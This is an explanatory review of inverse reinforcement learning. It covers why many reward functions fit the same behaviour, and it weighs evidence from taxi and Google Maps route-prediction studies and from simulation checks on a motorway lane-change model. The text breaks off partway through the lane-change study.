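# Judging inferred rewards when no ground-truth reward exists

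## What inverse reinforcement learning infers, and why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what someone was pursuing from a record of what they did. The methods produce a reward function, which gives a number to each situation and action, and they assume the person was trying to accumulate as much reward as possible. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and a computer learns behaviour that collects reward. IRL is for cases where nobody knows how to write the reward function down. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early application, in which engineers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres.

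Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave two uses for inferring a reward from behaviour: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Economists had arrived at much the same problem in the 1980s. Their structural models estimate people's preferences from their choices over time, to predict how people will respond to a change in taxes or rules. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two fields now use nearly identical mathematics. Both also face the difficulty that many different rewards explain the same behaviour.

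### From reward to behaviour and back

Suppose a driver sets out from the same junction every morning. A situation (a "state" in the technical literature) is whatever matters for the next decision, such as which junction the driver has reached and perhaps the hour and the traffic. An action is something the driver can do there, such as turning left. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next situation, given the present one and the action taken. They are 0 or 1 if a left turn always leads to the same street, and in between if a level crossing sometimes blocks the way. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, for instance turning left at the first junction on 73 mornings in 100.

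The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives a number to taking action a in situation s and arriving in situation s′. Over a whole trip the driver collects

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. At γ = 0.9, a pleasant street two steps ahead counts for 0.81 of what it would count for now. At γ = 1 there is no discounting.

At each junction the driver has to weigh the immediate reward of a turn together with everything that may follow from it. Write Q(s, a) for that sum. A driver who never erred and never had a whim would take the action with the highest Q every time. Real people vary, so the method needs a choice model, an assumption that links reward to action. The usual one is the softmax rule:

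π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over every action b open to the driver, and σ is the noise scale. The driver nearly always takes the best action when σ is close to zero and picks almost at random when σ is very large. Doubling both the reward and σ doesn't change the policy, so researchers commonly set σ to 1 and measure reward in units of noise. Q also accounts for noise in the driver's later choices by giving each later situation s the value V(s) = σ log Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)/σ).

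The noise has two interpretations. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat it as random mistakes, which suits people because they often fail to choose the best action in complex tasks. Rawat and Rust explain that economists instead assume the driver makes no mistakes and responds each morning to considerations the researcher cannot see. If these considerations follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the same formula results, so behaviour alone does not show which interpretation is right.

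Inference runs the rule backwards. For any candidate reward, the likelihood of a set of recorded trips is the probability that the model gives to them. It is a product over every step of every trip:

L = Π π(a | s) · p(s′ | s, a)

The transition probabilities p do not depend on the reward, so they drop out when one compares candidates. To keep the search manageable, researchers often assume a linear reward, a weighted sum of features that they have chosen in advance:

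R(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

A feature φ might be the length of a road or the presence of a left turn, and its weight w is how much the driver likes or dislikes it. The algorithm looks for the weights that make the driver's observed behaviour most likely. For linear rewards, it stops when a simulated driver following the fitted reward has the same average total for each feature as the real driver.

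It is easy to check whether the inferred weights are right in a simulation, where the true reward is known. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a reward, trained an artificial expert to pursue it, and gave the IRL algorithm only the expert's behaviour. They could then compare the inferred reward with the one they had written. Arora and Doshi advise against comparing the numbers directly, since rewards that look different may lead to the same behaviour. They prefer to measure how much true reward someone would lose by acting on the inferred one. As they note, this calculation needs the true reward, so it is only useful for testing a method under development.

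The driver's reward is not written down anywhere, and the driver may be unable to put it into words. A researcher who studies people has to infer their rewards from their behaviour, their opinions, and what they do when their environment changes.

### Two streets and some roadworks

Suppose a left turn takes the driver to a quiet street and a right turn to a busy one, and both streets lead to the driver's workplace, where the trip ends. Two different rewards could describe what the driver wants. Reward A, for a driver who likes quiet, gives 2 for driving along the quiet street, 1 for driving along the busy street and 0 for turning. Reward B, for a driver who likes turning left, gives 1 for turning left and 0 for everything else.

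With no discounting and a noise scale of 1, A makes the left-hand trip worth 2 and the right-hand trip worth 1. The softmax rule then gives left a probability of e²/(e² + e¹), or 73%. Under B the two trips are worth 1 and 0, so the probability of left is e¹/(e¹ + e⁰), which is also 73%.

More data will not distinguish A from B. If the driver turned left on 73 of 100 mornings, the log-likelihood is −58.3 under both. The data can still rule out other rewards, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which would make the driver equally likely to choose either option and has a log-likelihood of −69.3. A million mornings would give a more precise estimate of the 73%, but A and B would still fit the data equally well.

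Now suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that left leads to the busy street and right to the quiet one. Reward A predicts left 27% of the time, while reward B still predicts it 73% of the time. In a simulation whose author had programmed A, the fault in B would be easy to detect, because a car that followed B through the roadworks would collect an average of 1.27 units of A's reward per trip, compared with 1.73 for a car that followed A and 1.5 for one that chose by coin toss.

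Both rewards fit the linear form, with one weight for the quiet street, one for the busy street and one for turning left. What the mornings before the roadworks reveal is a single quantity:

w_quiet − w_busy + w_left = 1

Reward A satisfies this with weights 2, 1 and 0, and Reward B with weights 0, 0 and 1. After the roadworks the driver's choice depends on w_busy − w_quiet + w_left, which the earlier mornings leave open. A researcher who lists only the kinds of street as features will end up with A, give or take a constant. One who lists only turns will end up with B. Each will report the same fit, and in each case the list of features did the choosing. (Watching the driver both before and after the roadworks would fill in the missing quantity, and there are theorems on how different the environments must be for this to work in general.)

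### Potential shaping

A and B belong to a large family of rewards, and the family has a formula. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. Give every situation s an arbitrary number Φ(s), called its potential. Then, to the reward for each step, add the discounted potential of the situation the step leads to and subtract the potential of the situation it leaves:

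R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. To get from Reward A to Reward B, set the potential to 1 at the starting junction, 2 at the quiet street, 1 at the busy street and 0 at the workplace, with γ = 1:

| Step | Reward A | Add potential of next situation | Subtract potential of present one | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left, into the quiet street | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
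| Turn right, into the busy street | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drive along the quiet street to work | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Drive along the busy street to work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

This works because the potentials cancel along the way. The driver gains each street's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. Grześ (2017) shows in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping changes the total reward for a trip of N steps by γᴺΦ(end) − Φ(start). Every trip begins at the same junction, so the start term shifts all trips equally and cannot affect the choice between them. The end term can affect it if trips may end in different places, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever a trip ends. In his example, one destination has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, while another has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without discounting, shaping makes the destination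 with no reward look better. The same problem would arise with the two streets if the trip ended on arrival in the street and A gave its reward at that point. Potentials of 2 and 1 would then widen the gap between the routes from 1 to 2 and raise the predicted share of left turns to 88%.

Ng, Harada and Russell studied perfect decision-makers. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gives a short proof that shaping also leaves the likelihood unchanged for softmax choosers, because it shifts the value of every action in a given situation by the same amount and the softmax rule depends only on differences. Many rewards therefore tie for the highest likelihood, and which one a likelihood-maximising algorithm returns depends on its starting point or on a convention its designer added. Bayesian versions of IRL show the ambiguity more clearly by returning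 a distribution over plausible rewards, but among the tied rewards that distribution only reproduces what the researcher assumed beforehand.

The driver's behaviour is described by one number, the share of left turns, but a reward must assign a number to each of four steps. That leaves three numbers free, the potentials of the junction and the two streets. Economists call rewards "observationally equivalent" if they imply the same behaviour in the observed setting. They call the question of whether unlimited data would single out one reward the "problem of identification".

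In general, rewards that fit the same behaviour can differ by slightly more than potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited observations of softmax behaviour in one environment determine the reward up to potential shaping and one other kind of change. When an action can lead to several outcomes, the reward for one can be raised and the reward for another lowered, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. The reward for steps that cannot happen can be anything. The proof covers finite sets of situations and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to far more general sets, including continuous ones, where the reward is again determined up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in cases that never occur.

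Impossible steps matter because roadworks can make them possible. Before the swap, nobody could turn left into the busy street. The shaping formula would give that step 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, and it would give a right turn into the quiet street 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. A reward defined this way would still agree with A after the swap. Reward B pays 1 for a left turn wherever it leads, so the old street map is built into it. Fu and colleagues argued more generally that shaping that depends only on the action taken stops being harmless once the action leads somewhere else. Skalse and colleagues later showed that if the reward may depend on where a step leads, then wherever the transition probabilities change, the old behaviour puts essentially no limit on the inferred reward for the new steps.

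Fu and colleagues also proposed a remedy in 2017, making the inferred reward depend only on situations, not actions. In small random environments with 16 situations and four actions, this recovered the hidden reward up to a constant. When the inferred reward could also depend on actions, the method recovered a shaped version, which did only marginally better than acting at random after the transition probabilities changed. In a maze whose wall they moved, agents trained on action-dependent rewards went back along their old path, which was now blocked.

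In the two-street example, the remedy would exclude B and keep A, which would be wrong for a driver who really does dislike turning across oncoming traffic. Rawat and Rust raise the same objection for economic applications, where what people gain nearly always depends on what they do, and add that the proof also requires actions whose outcomes are certain. Economists have tended to use an anchor instead, which means assuming that they already know the reward of one action in every situation. Suppose a researcher sets the rewards for turning right and for driving on along either street to zero. The reward for turning left must then be 1 to match the 73%, which gives Reward B. If A is the true reward, the researcher's model fits the behaviour perfectly but gives a wrong forecast. Some anchors are easier to believe, such as one that Rawat and Rust cite from a 2026 model by Lee, Sudhir and Wang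 of people who read fiction in instalments, where the option to stop reading has a payoff of zero.

### A reward that fits anything

One member of the family deserves separate treatment, because it shows how little a good fit can mean. Rawat and Rust call it the "trivial estimator". Count how often the driver takes each action in each situation, and declare the logarithm of that frequency to be the reward:

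R(s, a) = log π(a | s)

With the noise scale at 1, this reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. Suppose every later situation has value zero. Then Q(s, a) is log π(a | s), and the softmax rule, which takes exponentials, returns π(a | s). The value of the present situation is the logarithm of the sum of all the action probabilities. They sum to 1, so this value is log 1 = 0, which confirms the assumption.

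For the driver, the estimator gives log 0.73 = −0.31 for turning left and log 0.27 = −1.31 for turning right. The difference is 1, as it is under A and B. Each street allows only one action, so the reward there is log 1 = 0. Shaping Reward A with each situation's value as its potential (2.31 at the junction, 2 at the quiet street and 1 at the busy one) gives the same numbers. After the roadworks, the estimator still predicts 73% left, because its reward only encodes the driver's habits.

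The argument doesn't require the driver to want anything, so the same method would fit someone who steers by rolling dice. The estimator also arises in practice. Fu and colleagues showed that the simplest step-by-step version of their algorithm converges on exactly this reward, and in their experiments an agent trained on it learned to imitate the expert and little else.

Most studies of people use far more restricted rewards, for which a good fit is informative. A reward with three weights could have failed to match behaviour at thousands of junctions, so a match gives some confidence that those three features summarise what the driver does there. Different rewards within the restricted family may still fit equally well, as they did for the quiet street, the busy street and the left turn.

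### Three claims about an inferred reward

Researchers who report recovering someone's reward may mean any of three things, and evidence for one may not support another at all.

The most modest claim is that the reward, combined with the choice model, predicts what the person will do in the setting where the data came from. Rewards A and B support this equally well, and so does the log of the choice probability. The ambiguity is therefore harmless for a navigation company that wants to know which way drivers will turn tomorrow. More generally, Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity matters only if the equivalent rewards lead to different results in the intended use. But someone who only wants such predictions hardly needs a reward, because a table of past frequencies, or any method that copies behaviour directly, would work.

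Prediction after change is the claim that an inferred reward will still predict behaviour when the environment changes. This is the traditional argument for inferring a reward. Arora and Doshi, following Russell, say that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies. Economists rely on the same idea. Denmark's tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world, and it has varied so little that past data could not show what a cut would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then used them to compute what would happen under other taxes.

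Whether such a forecast can be trusted depends on what changes. If a toll worth 1 unit of reward is added to the quiet street and the roads stay the same, Rewards A and B both predict an even split, but if the destinations are swapped, their predictions differ. Rawat and Rust cite proofs that some forecasts of this kind are the same for every equivalent reward, but the rest depend on assumptions they describe as hard to verify.

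The most ambitious claim is that the reward represents what the person values. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) builds this claim into how it defines the problem of aligning machines with people. The human and robot share the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at first and has to work out. The Danish study also makes this type of claim when it concludes that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol would leave most citizens better off.

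Predicting behaviour correctly, even after a change, is not enough to show that a reward captures what the driver wants. Consider Reward C, which gives −1 for the quiet street and −2 for the busy one. It predicts 73% left before the roadworks and 27% after, exactly as A does. But A makes every trip's reward positive and C makes it negative, so they have opposite implications for whether the driver would be better off staying at home. A driver may also have an unwanted habit that persists whatever the roadworks. A reward that includes this habit will predict the driver's choices well but treat the habit as something the driver wants. Separating people's aims from their failings is a further problem.

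The 27% of mornings on which the driver turns right raise the same difficulty. The formula, the fit and the forecast are identical whether those turns are mistakes or the driver had a reason each time that the researcher could not see. A car that always goes left would correct the driver's mistakes in the first case, but in the second it would override a deliberate choice about one day in four.

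## Taxi and car routes: predicting trips the model has not seen

The simplest substitute for a known reward is a prediction test. Researchers fit a reward to some of the recorded behaviour and see how well it predicts the rest, the held-out data. Route choice suits this test because GPS devices record thousands of trips and a road map shows which other routes the driver could have taken.

### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

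The founding study is *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in which Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They matched the records to a map of over 300,000 road segments and split them at long stops into about 13,000 trips. After discarding roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too noisy or too full of loops, they fitted the reward to a fifth of the remainder and tested it on the other 7,403 trips.

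The reward was a linear function of 22 features, which counted a route's miles in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and its turns of each kind, from straight on to hard left. The same weights applied to all 25 drivers and every destination. A route's probability under the model was proportional to the exponential of its total reward. On a road map, where a given turn always leads to the same street, this amounts to applying the softmax rule at every junction.

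Each model predicted the route of a test trip from its start and end points. One baseline predicted the fastest route without learning from driver data. Another, maximum margin planning, chose weights that made the driver's route score better than every alternative by a margin. It outputs a best route but no probabilities.

The closest rival, the action-based model, assumes that drivers judge each turn by the best route that follows it. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first street. The action-based model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the route with its own first street gets 50% and the others get 25% each. The maximum entropy model gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues also predicted the best route under the action-based model's weights, and the fourth row below shows the result.

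| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched on at least 90% of distance | Average log probability of the route driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

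Maximum entropy did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But predicting the fastest route matched 72% of the distance. Learning from the drivers raised that figure by about six points, and raised the share of trips matched almost completely by about ten.

### Overlap, whole routes and single turns

In the original paper on the Pittsburgh model, 78.79% is the average share of a trip's distance on which the predicted and actual routes coincide. The model predicted 52.98% of trips correctly, even allowing a 10% discrepancy. The paper therefore does not support Rawat and Rust's description of the model, in their 2026 survey, as "correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths in a holdout sample".

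Average overlap doesn't show how often a model predicts a whole route. A model can reach 80% by getting eight miles right in every ten-mile trip, without ever predicting a whole route, or by getting four trips in five exactly right and missing the fifth completely. The Pittsburgh model was somewhere in between. If 53% of trips overlapped by 90% to 100%, the other 47% must have overlapped by about 55% to 66% on average to produce the overall figure. On those trips, drivers covered an average of at least a third of the distance on roads the model had not predicted.

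Counting single turns gives an even higher figure. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the same taxi data to fit a richer reward, with features for time of day, live traffic reports and individual road segments, this time fitting it to 80% of the trips and testing it on the other 20%. The model predicted 93.2% of the decisions at junctions, 82.6% of the distance, and 61.0% of trips to the 90% standard. Small errors add up over a trip. If mistakes were independent, ten decisions in a row at 93.2% would all be right only 49% of the time. Arora and Doshi object to counting matched actions for a related reason, that one wrong action in a crucial situation can ruin the whole task but barely affect the score.

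No model could reach 100% on whole routes, because people choose different routes from one another and the same person's choices vary. As part of the same work, Ziebart and colleagues showed 21 students a map with seven routes between two familiar places and asked which they would take in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. No route got more than eight votes in any situation. A model that predicted one route for everybody would therefore have been right at most 38% of the time, however well it fit the students as a group.

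### Held-out log-likelihood

Researchers usually allow for this variation by scoring the model's probabilities. Suppose a researcher has held out ten mornings on which the driver from the two-street example, who turns left on 73% of mornings, made seven left turns and three right turns. The held-out log-likelihood adds up the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each turn the driver made.

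| Model's probability of a left turn | Mornings guessed correctly | Calculation | Held-out log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 7 | 7 log 0.73 + 3 log 0.27 | −6.13 |
| 99% | 7 | 7 log 0.99 + 3 log 0.01 | −13.89 |
| 50% | 5 on average | 10 log 0.5 | −6.93 |

Scores closer to zero are better. The first two models both predict "left" every morning, so they are equally accurate, but the second scores worse than a coin toss because it gave a probability of 1% to something that happened three times in ten.

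The last column of the Pittsburgh results works the same way, except that each term is a whole route. (The paper's caption says these figures come from withheld trips, but its text says training trips.) The gap between −7.91 and −6.85 means the maximum entropy model typically gave the route driven about 2.9 times the probability that the action-based model gave it. Both models used the same 22 features but linked reward to choice differently. A held-out score measures the reward and the choice model together, so a poor score doesn't show which one is at fault.

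Holding out data protects against overfitting, where a flexible model fits quirks of its training trips, but it cannot distinguish observationally equivalent rewards. For example, Reward A, Reward B and the log of the choice probability would all score −6.13 on these ten mornings.

### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied the same approach to a network of about 200 million road segments. It fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and reported a 16–24% improvement in route quality "at a global scale". Rawat and Rust repeat the figure without explaining what "quality" means.

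Google's evaluation counted a predicted route as correct only if it matched the route driven on every road segment. It did not use user ratings or journey times. The baseline was the fastest route after hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the baseline matched 42.8% of car trips and the inferred reward matched 49.6%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 16% of the baseline. Average overlap with the driven route rose by much less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%, a relative gain of 24%, but this result covers only nine metropolitan areas because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles.

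The results are still impressive, because the average car trip in the data covered about 100 road segments and a prediction failed if it got even one wrong.

Tests in the nine areas show where the improvement came from. All the inferred rewards in the table use the team's algorithm, which assumes that drivers consider every option for the next few road segments and only the best route after that.

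| Car trips in nine areas | Exact matches | Average overlap | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | 65.7% | none |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 68.2% | none |
| Linear reward | 45.5% | 69.7% | 3.93 |
| Neural network reward | 46.3% | 69.6% | 3.59 |
| Separate parameter for each road segment | 49.3% | 71.0% | 26.75 |
| Neural network plus segment parameters | 50.3% | 70.9% | 2.88 |

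The choice of algorithm made little difference. With the richest kind of reward, maximum entropy matched 50.1% of car trips, against 50.3% for the team's own method. The segment parameters mattered more. A reward with only the segment parameters beat the linear reward by almost four points on exact matches but did far worse on likelihood. Like the model that predicted 99% left, it probably gave very little probability to some routes that people took.

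A parameter for one road segment can stand for almost anything about it. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed, and the hand-tuned baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. Drivers used the road anyway, and the fitted model gave it a large positive reward. In Spokane, the model gave a large negative reward to a segment that the map wrongly showed as drivable. Barnes and colleagues present both cases as the model correcting errors in the data, which does help anyone who needs directions. But the model has recorded facts about a gate and a street as if they were preferences. If the owner began to lock the gate in Nottingham, the model would keep routing drivers along the road until someone updated the map or refitted the model.

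### Which trips to hold back

Both Pittsburgh studies pooled the trips of all 25 drivers before dividing them, so most drivers in the test set would also have had trips in the fitting set, perhaps between the same two places. The scores therefore measure how well the reward predicts more trips by these drivers in this city. To find out whether it predicts the routes of taxi drivers in general, researchers would need to hold back every trip by some of the drivers. Predicting those drivers' routes could be much harder, judging by how much the students disagreed about a route they all knew.

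Barnes and colleagues split two weeks of trips by date. This guards against a reward that has learned the effects of one day's accident, although two weeks is too short to include a change of season or many new roads. They also fitted separate rewards to different regions and tested each one in the others. Accuracy fell, which they attribute to local preferences, but differences in the roads or in how well the map describes them could also have contributed. They could not test the full 360-million-parameter model this way, because its parameters for individual road segments have no meaning on other roads.

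It also matters which trips researchers discard before splitting the data. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later counterpart to the Pittsburgh work, started with over 1.7 million GPS records of taxi trips in Porto and had 19,359 left after filtering, which it split 70/30 by trip. Its filters removed trips with loops, as did those in Pittsburgh and at Google. This is reasonable because loops often come from GPS errors and can cause trouble for the algorithms, but it also removes trips by drivers who got lost or circled the block looking for parking. The scores are therefore for relatively tidy trips, on which drivers' choices are likely to look more purposeful than usual.

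### Predicting without a reward

If a model without a reward predicts the held-out trips equally well, the score is evidence only that drivers' behaviour is regular enough to predict, not that they are pursuing the inferred reward. A prediction test therefore needs a reward-free baseline. The natural choice is direct imitation, which learns the probability of each turn from past turns.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* compared its inferred reward with simple baselines that looked up what drivers had previously done at the same junction, given either the last few road segments or the approximate destination. The best baseline predicted 86.2% of turns, compared with 91.0% for the inferred reward without time and traffic information and 93.2% with it. On whole trips, lookup correctly predicted 62.5% of the distance and the inferred reward 82.6%. Predicting the fastest route, which involves learning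 nothing from the drivers, scored 72.5%, also better than lookup.

The lookup method did badly because it ran out of matching past trips. Its accuracy on turns fell from 85.8% to 59.3% when it divided the map into four million possible destinations instead of treating the city as one. The inferred reward avoided this problem because anything learned about interstates on one side of Pittsburgh applied on the other. But a direct imitator can generalise this way too if it has the same road features.

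Zhao and Liang (2022) ran that fairer comparison in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling*, using 24,470 taxi trips from a Shanghai district with 712 road links. They kept only trips of at least 15 links, because on shorter ones about 80% of drivers took the shortest path and the models hardly differed. Their imitator and their inverse reinforcement learning model had the same input features and the same kind of neural network for choosing turns. When they divided the trips at random, the inverse reinforcement learning model did better on every measure.

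They then tested the models on destinations that had not appeared in the fitting data. With 100 or 1,000 trips, the imitator did much worse than the model with a reward. With 10,000 trips, the two performed similarly. Assuming that drivers pursue a reward helped the model learn from little data, but once data were plentiful, the predictions for new destinations no longer gave much reason to prefer the reward-based explanation.

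The inferred reward itself is also hard to read as a list of preferences. Its most influential feature by far was the shortest distance from the present link to the destination, which the researchers had calculated in advance. They found that destination features like this one stopped simulated taxis from going round in circles. A bonus for being close to the destination is much like the potentials in potential shaping, in that it tells the driver how well placed a junction is and nothing about which roads are pleasant. (The model also learned that drivers dislike turns, left turns especially, which is easier to interpret.)

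Barnes and colleagues had no direct imitation baseline, for a practical reason. An imitator has to learn what to do at each junction for every possible destination, and then has to run at every step of every request. A reward can be computed once for each road segment and stored, after which an ordinary search algorithm finds the best route to any destination. This is a strong argument for using a reward in a navigation service, but it doesn't show that a reward predicts routes better than imitation would, and the Google results can't show whether it does.

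*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) lists Zhao and Liang's method as a strong baseline, alongside sequence models such as RoutesFormer (2024). These sequence models improve predictions by learning regularities over long stretches of a trip. Models can now predict routes well with or without a reward.

### When prediction is enough

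Prediction may be enough for suggesting routes. People who ask for directions would usually be happy with the route that others who know the roads would take. They don't need to know whether a street scores well because drivers like it or because the map is wrong about a gate, so the ambiguity among equivalent rewards doesn't matter to them.

Testing a reward by its predictions has other advantages. It requires no theory of what drivers ought to want, and anyone with the data can repeat the test. It can also show that a researcher is wrong even when the reward looks sensible. In Pittsburgh, it distinguished between five models that all had plausible rationales. And if a reward and its choice model can't predict ordinary trips on unchanged roads, there is little reason to trust their forecasts about a new toll.

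Even so, predicting a route is different from recommending one. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledged that the quality of a recommendation is difficult to assess, and measured prediction instead. An exact-match score penalises a model for suggesting a better route that the driver didn't know about. It also rewards a model for copying drivers' mistakes, although choosing experienced taxi drivers reduces that problem. Google's trips came from people who had navigation switched on. Some of them were presumably following its instructions, so the reward may partly reflect the advice that Google Maps was already giving.

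An inferred reward is harder to judge when it is used for more than directions. In their review *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) consider a traveller who avoids a toll road. The traveller may be sensitive to price, have a school deadline to meet, lack access to a vehicle, or not know about the road. Congestion caused by other drivers or a gap in the GPS data could also produce the same record. A flexible enough reward can fit the record whichever of the six explanations is true, and predict tomorrow's trip equally well in each case. But the explanations imply very different outcomes if the city abolished the toll, and only some of them concern what the traveller values.

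Tran and colleagues conclude that held-out trips test how well a model predicts behavior for the people, roads and actions in the data, and that evidence on real interventions and on transfer between road networks remains limited. In the Shanghai study, which is typical, Zhao and Liang deleted a road link from their map and showed that the model produced new routes around the gap. The closure was hypothetical, so there were no real detours to compare with the model's routes.

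## Motorway lane changes: running the inferred reward forward

Held-out likelihood scores each decision from the situation the driver was actually in. A more demanding test is to place a simulated driver at the start, let it act on the inferred reward, and compare the outcome with what people did. Statisticians call this kind of test a posterior predictive check. Models that predict single decisions well can fail it badly. A study of German motorway traffic shows how hard it can be to find out why a model failed.

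### Fit, simulate, compare

Take again the driver who turned left on 73 of 100 mornings. Fitting the model gives a posterior, which is a distribution over plausible values of the probability of a left turn, centred near 73%. The researcher draws a value from it, simulates 100 mornings, and repeats this a few thousand times. In symbols,

p(y_rep | y) = ∫ p(y_rep | θ) p(θ | y) dθ

where y is the observed behaviour, θ stands for the model's parameters and y_rep is a simulated record of the same size as the real one. As *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) explains, one can also simulate from the single best-fitting θ, but this leaves out the uncertainty about θ. For this driver, the simulated number of left turns would then have a standard deviation of about 4 instead of 6.

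Next, the researcher chooses which patterns to compare. The share of left turns is a poor choice because fitting the model has already matched it. It is better to count how often the driver switches from one turn to the other between mornings. The model treats the mornings as independent, so simulated drivers switch about 39 times in 100 mornings and hardly ever fewer than 20. Suppose the real driver took all 27 right turns in a single run, while a nearby school was on holiday. The driver then switched only twice, so the model has missed a pattern in the order of the turns. The log-likelihood can't be used to detect this, since it is −58.3 whatever the order.

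*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) describes a full check of this kind. The researchers drew 2,000 sets of parameters for each group of participants and simulated a whole dataset from each set. They compared the simulated and real averages for how often participants chose to work, how often they switched, and how much they earned. An average counted as reproduced if more than 97.5% of the simulated values fell within 0.05 of the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1. It counted as not reproduced if fewer than 2.5% did, and as undecided in between. Because these are group averages, a model could pass if its errors about individuals cancelled out.

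A match shows only that the chosen pattern would be unsurprising if the model were true. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, argue that the strength of this evidence depends on how likely a false model would have been to fail. By that standard, matching the share of left turns provides almost no evidence for the model. *Prior-Posterior Derived-Predictive Consistency Checks for Post-Estimation Calculated Quantities of Interest (QOI-Check)* (2024) points out that these checks use the same data to fit the model and to judge it. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) adds that a posterior might pass perfectly even if it wrongly put all its weight on the best-fitting value.

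Observationally equivalent rewards imply the same policy and therefore produce the same simulations, so this test can't distinguish between them. Rewards A and B would both give about 39 lane changes, and both would miss the school holiday. Passing the test therefore supports only the claim that the reward and the choice model together reproduce behaviour in the observed setting, and failing it can be evidence against that claim.

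### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a pedestrian crosses a road in 50 steps and never walks in front of a car. One model gives 99% probability to what the pedestrian does at each step and 1% to walking in front of a car. Its log-likelihood is log 0.99 = −0.01 per step, which is close to perfect. But when the model runs by itself, a car hits the simulated pedestrian in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of crossings. A second model never walks in front of a car but splits its probability evenly between two harmless actions, one of which the pedestrian always takes. Its log-likelihood is far worse, at −0.69 per step, but no car ever hits its simulated pedestrian.

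Errors in simulation also affect later decisions. A likelihood calculation starts every prediction from a place the recorded driver reached, but a simulated driver who drifts slightly to one side has to make the next decision from there. A few seconds later, the simulated driver may be somewhere no recorded driver has been, where the data provide little evidence about the reward.

Cars can pose another difficulty because steering and speed vary continuously. The probability of a recorded path depends on how its reward compares with that of every path the car could have taken, and nobody can compute this exactly. *Does Unpredictability Influence Driving Behavior?* (2023), which inferred rewards from human lane changes, instead used an approximation based on the slope and curvature of the reward around the path the human drove. This approximation compares the human's path only with similar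 paths, so a very different path, such as one that ends in a crash, could have a higher reward without lowering the estimated probability of the human's path.

### 5,581 lane changes

Some designs for self-driving cars include a model of how nearby drivers will react to the car's movements. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, rebuilt one such model from a 2018 design by Sadigh and colleagues and tested it on drone recordings of motorway traffic at six places in Germany. The average recording covered 416 metres of road, and a car stayed in view for about 14 seconds. They extracted all 5,581 trips with a single lane change to the left from 57 of the 60 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers must return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model's reward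 doesn't represent that rule.

The reward has four features:

R = w_speed (v − v_d)² + w_lane exp(−c(y − y_lane)²) + w_edge exp(−c(y − y_edge)²) + w_collision G(x − x_other, y − y_other)

The first is the squared difference between the car's speed v and the driver's desired speed v_d. The researchers set v_d to the highest speed they had recorded for that driver. The second depends on the car's position across the road, y, and peaks at the centre of a lane. The third peaks at the edge of the road. In the fourth, G is a bell-shaped function centred on another vehicle, so it grows as the two cars get closer. A driver who likes to stay in lane and dislikes the other three would have a positive w_lane and three negative weights.

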